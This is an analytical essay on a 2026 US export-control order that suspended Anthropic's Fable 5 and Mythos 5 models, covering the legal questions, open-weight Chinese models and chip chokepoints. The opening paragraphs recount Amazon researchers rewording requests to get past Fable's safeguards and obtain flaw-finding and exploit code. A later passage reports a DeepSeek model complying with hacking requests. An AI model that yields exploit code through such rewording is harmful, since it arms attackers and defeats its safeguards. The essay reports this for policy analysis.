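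Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards by wording their requests so that the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the White House. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

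The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a public explanation from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. Gizmodo mentions an earlier worry that organisations connected to China had access to Mythos.

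In July, Kessler defended the order before a House committee. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised the alarm, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Its staff later gave the same tasks to other models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and every model they tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had also shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She called the government's response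 "way out of line with what's actually in the research report" in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The software industry made the same argument in the 1990s with its lists of foreign encryption products. Anthropic had better evidence because it compared the models' abilities instead of counting models. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and its tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. The comparison is also less relevant to Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Haiku 4.5's performance therefore does not address any fear officials had that Mythos would reach hostile users.

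The department lifted the order in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of American companies and government agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos for its other partners.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked more harmless programming requests, which Anthropic passed to the older Opus 4.8. The company promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and to provide staff and computing power for government tests. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began to draft a common scale for rating a bypass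 by four criteria:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. The government had no such scale when it issued the order.

The order resembles the 1996 rule that let firms export 56-bit encryption if they promised to work on key recovery. In both cases, officials used export permission to bargain for something no law let them require. They had more success with Anthropic, which could supply a better classifier in under three weeks and did not have to persuade customers to buy a product they disliked. Kessler told the House committee that other companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Since June,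 the government had asked developers to let it test advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The testing is voluntary, but Kessler's remark gives companies a strong reason to take part.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal proves the government could not sustain the restriction while similar abilities were available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but by June 30 the government also had the fix it said it had wanted from the start. Rozenshtein noted early on that both sides hoped to settle quickly, since a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry.

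### Why the shutdown worked

Zimmermann could not have obeyed an order like this one, because people on several continents already had copies of PGP when Customs agents first visited him, and every copy worked without him. Fable's weights, however, stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off, and every answer had to be computed there. The government had to find only one company, and that company had strong reasons to comply. Since users had no copy to run, the order stopped determined users as well as casual ones, which the encryption controls never did.

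The order also cost Americans access to a model they were entitled to use, because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. Similarly, in the 1990s, many Americans got a browser with 40-bit encryption because software companies could not easily keep a stronger version inside the country. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models.

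Even a company that could check its employees' nationalities would have had trouble complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses to look for every internal tool, sales platform and autonomous agent that might send requests to a controlled model. If a Canadian employee's request reached Fable through one of these, the business might have made an unlicensed export without noticing. The order restricted agent programs without banning their code, because any program that relied on Fable had to switch to another model or stop working.

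In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the software security firm Black Duck said that security managers around the world were now wary of hosted models that could suddenly disappear. The R Street Institute argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models and showed foreign customers that Washington had a "kill switch". Both effects are plausible. A hospital in Germany that keeps a copy of an open model can go on using it whatever the Commerce Department decides.

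Such a customer had a good alternative in GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released that June. Its release shows that foreign developers were not far behind, but it doesn't show that the order created the competition, because training a model takes months. GLM-5.2 was not equal to Mythos 5, since AISI's tests put it four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. That gap hardly matters for drafting letters or fixing ordinary software, but it could matter a good deal for the abilities that worried the government, so the order may have withheld something that attackers could not yet download. The cost to American firms depends on how many customers switched suppliers in those 18 days and did not come back, and nobody has published a count.

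### Is using a model an export?

The order again raised the question Zimmermann's lawyer had asked, "what is an export?", this time about a product that never leaves the provider's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal basis in detail. Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence, effective immediately. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This time it cited a provision on military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to foreigners from every country, and BIS did not explain what military-intelligence use it had in mind.

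Both ordinary and deemed exports involve handing over controlled technology or software, and a Fable user does not obviously receive either. The user types a request and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release its technology to the viewer, and that potential access is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

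The government could argue that access gradually gives away the model through distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. But the EAR do not treat releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can, with much effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable a deemed export.

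Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory. The EAR define technology as information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, and they control some software for cyberattacks, so an answer that explains how to build such software might itself be an export. This theory fits what officials said they feared. But it would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, and the letter restricted the models as a whole, even for harmless requests such as shortening a contract for a lawyer. Rozenshtein thinks that to justify a total ban, the government would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's bypass.

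The law is clearer for the weights. If the weights are controlled at all, a foreign researcher at Anthropic who works on them directly probably receives controlled technology. But a rule limited to such people would not have affected Fable's customers, and it could have excluded some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

The House also seems to have doubted that existing export controls covered remote access. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Rozenshtein explains that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of hosted software.

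The *Harvard Law Review* essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the published exclusion because so many people were using Fable. That argument looks weak, since Anthropic had widely distributed the model's answers but had never released the software that produced them to the public. The exclusion fit PGP much better because its source code had been published.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Its products depended on Anthropic's models, and its software developers included Canadians working in Canada. Legion said the order was causing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked the court to cancel it. It also argued that the government was restricting "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from some controls. The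 government lifted the order a week later, and whether remote access is an export remains undecided. The government had also relaxed its rules in the Karn and Bernstein cases before a higher court could settle them.

The order had several of the faults that Judge Fletcher found in the encryption rules. Officials acted by private letter, gave no detailed reasons and set no date for a further decision. Kessler said that BIS had not sought an interagency review and did not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which an ordinary licence decision would require. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government was making major policy through letters to individual companies instead of rules for everyone. Anthropic held that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but under a law with a fair and open procedure.

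### American proposals on Chinese models

None of this would work against a model that people already have on their own computers. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the debate in Washington therefore turned to the American companies that use or host Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and one proposal would make companies liable for hosting the models, according to Lawfare. The technology companies' open letter against restrictions on open weights was partly a response to such ideas.

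The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, argued for restrictions in August. It cited five CAISI reports on Chinese open models since January 2025. In one test, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online fraud, from hijacking webcams to romance scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. CNAS also said that Chinese developers relied on smuggled American chips and on distilling American models, and that their products were displacing those of American open-model developers.

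The value of a ban depends on which of these complaints it is meant to address. A ban on commercial use could protect American developers from competition, because the large companies they want as customers would obey it. It would do much less about hacking, since criminals would ignore it and could also use American models with their safeguards removed. MacCarthy (2026) concludes in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* that the government should require safety tests for every model, wherever it comes from.

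The government's own testing plan, by contrast, excluded open models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on August 4 that the White House had drawn up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release and did not intend to publish it. People briefed on the framework said it covered only closed models with leading abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. The framework also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release.

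That last provision is realistic. Excluding open models from testing before release is harder to defend, because their developers cannot add a classifier afterwards the way Anthropic did for Fable. Officials may have reasoned that voluntary testing by American developers would not affect the leading open models, which were Chinese, and that any extra burden would put American open models further behind.

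The idea of a ban was still around in the autumn, but it had not become much more definite. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government is better placed to limit the supply, because it has authority over the companies that publish the strongest open models. Nine days before President Xi praised open source in Shanghai, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed how to curb foreign access to the companies' most advanced models, and the options went as far as banning public release (CNAS, 2026).

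Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a three-level policy that was taking shape by August. Companies would freely publish models with basic abilities, submit leading models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Cheung and Wang also explain why the government would not want to stop open releases altogether. Open models help make up for China's shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers something to design their products for. Releasing them also lets China take advantage of the United States' lack of legal means to control published weights.

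Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted in August that observers had been predicting a crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, yet Chinese companies had kept publishing open weights. In October the Chinese government announced draft export controls, which CNAS described in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* as a sign that the government might be moving away from its long support for open models. The draft can still change, and even a strict final version could not take back the copies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

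If China does hold back its best new models, a licence requirement in the United States would delay the spread of dangerous abilities for longer. This would not require much agreement between the two governments, since China could restrict its models purely to keep an advantage. But developers in other countries could still publish their own models.

### Which chokepoints still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints", meaning places where a few parties control something scarce. The June order shows that a hosting service, unlike a published file, is one of these chokepoints, at least when the service is American and the model is not available anywhere else.

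Advanced chips are the other obvious candidate for export controls. CEPA points out that Huawei can produce only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories can, and argues that Washington should build on this lead. In an August 2026 essay for Just Security, Schiffer thinks controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays on China, but that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

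The record so far supports Schiffer's more modest claim. According to Cheung and Wang, leading Chinese AI founders believe the shortage of computing power has left China about two years behind the United States. Yet on the tests of general ability and hacking, Chinese open models are less than a year behind. Chinese developers seem to have made up part of the difference with more efficient training, distillation, smuggled chips and computers rented in other countries. The Remote Access Security Act might block some of those rentals. Smuggling and distillation require other measures, such as location checks in chips and closer monitoring of hosted accounts.

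Chip controls limit what Chinese developers can train, but they may also have encouraged the open releases that worry American officials. A company without enough chips to serve customers worldwide can still win users by publishing its weights and letting them find their own hardware. Cheung and Wang describe China's support for open models as a deliberate response to such constraints.
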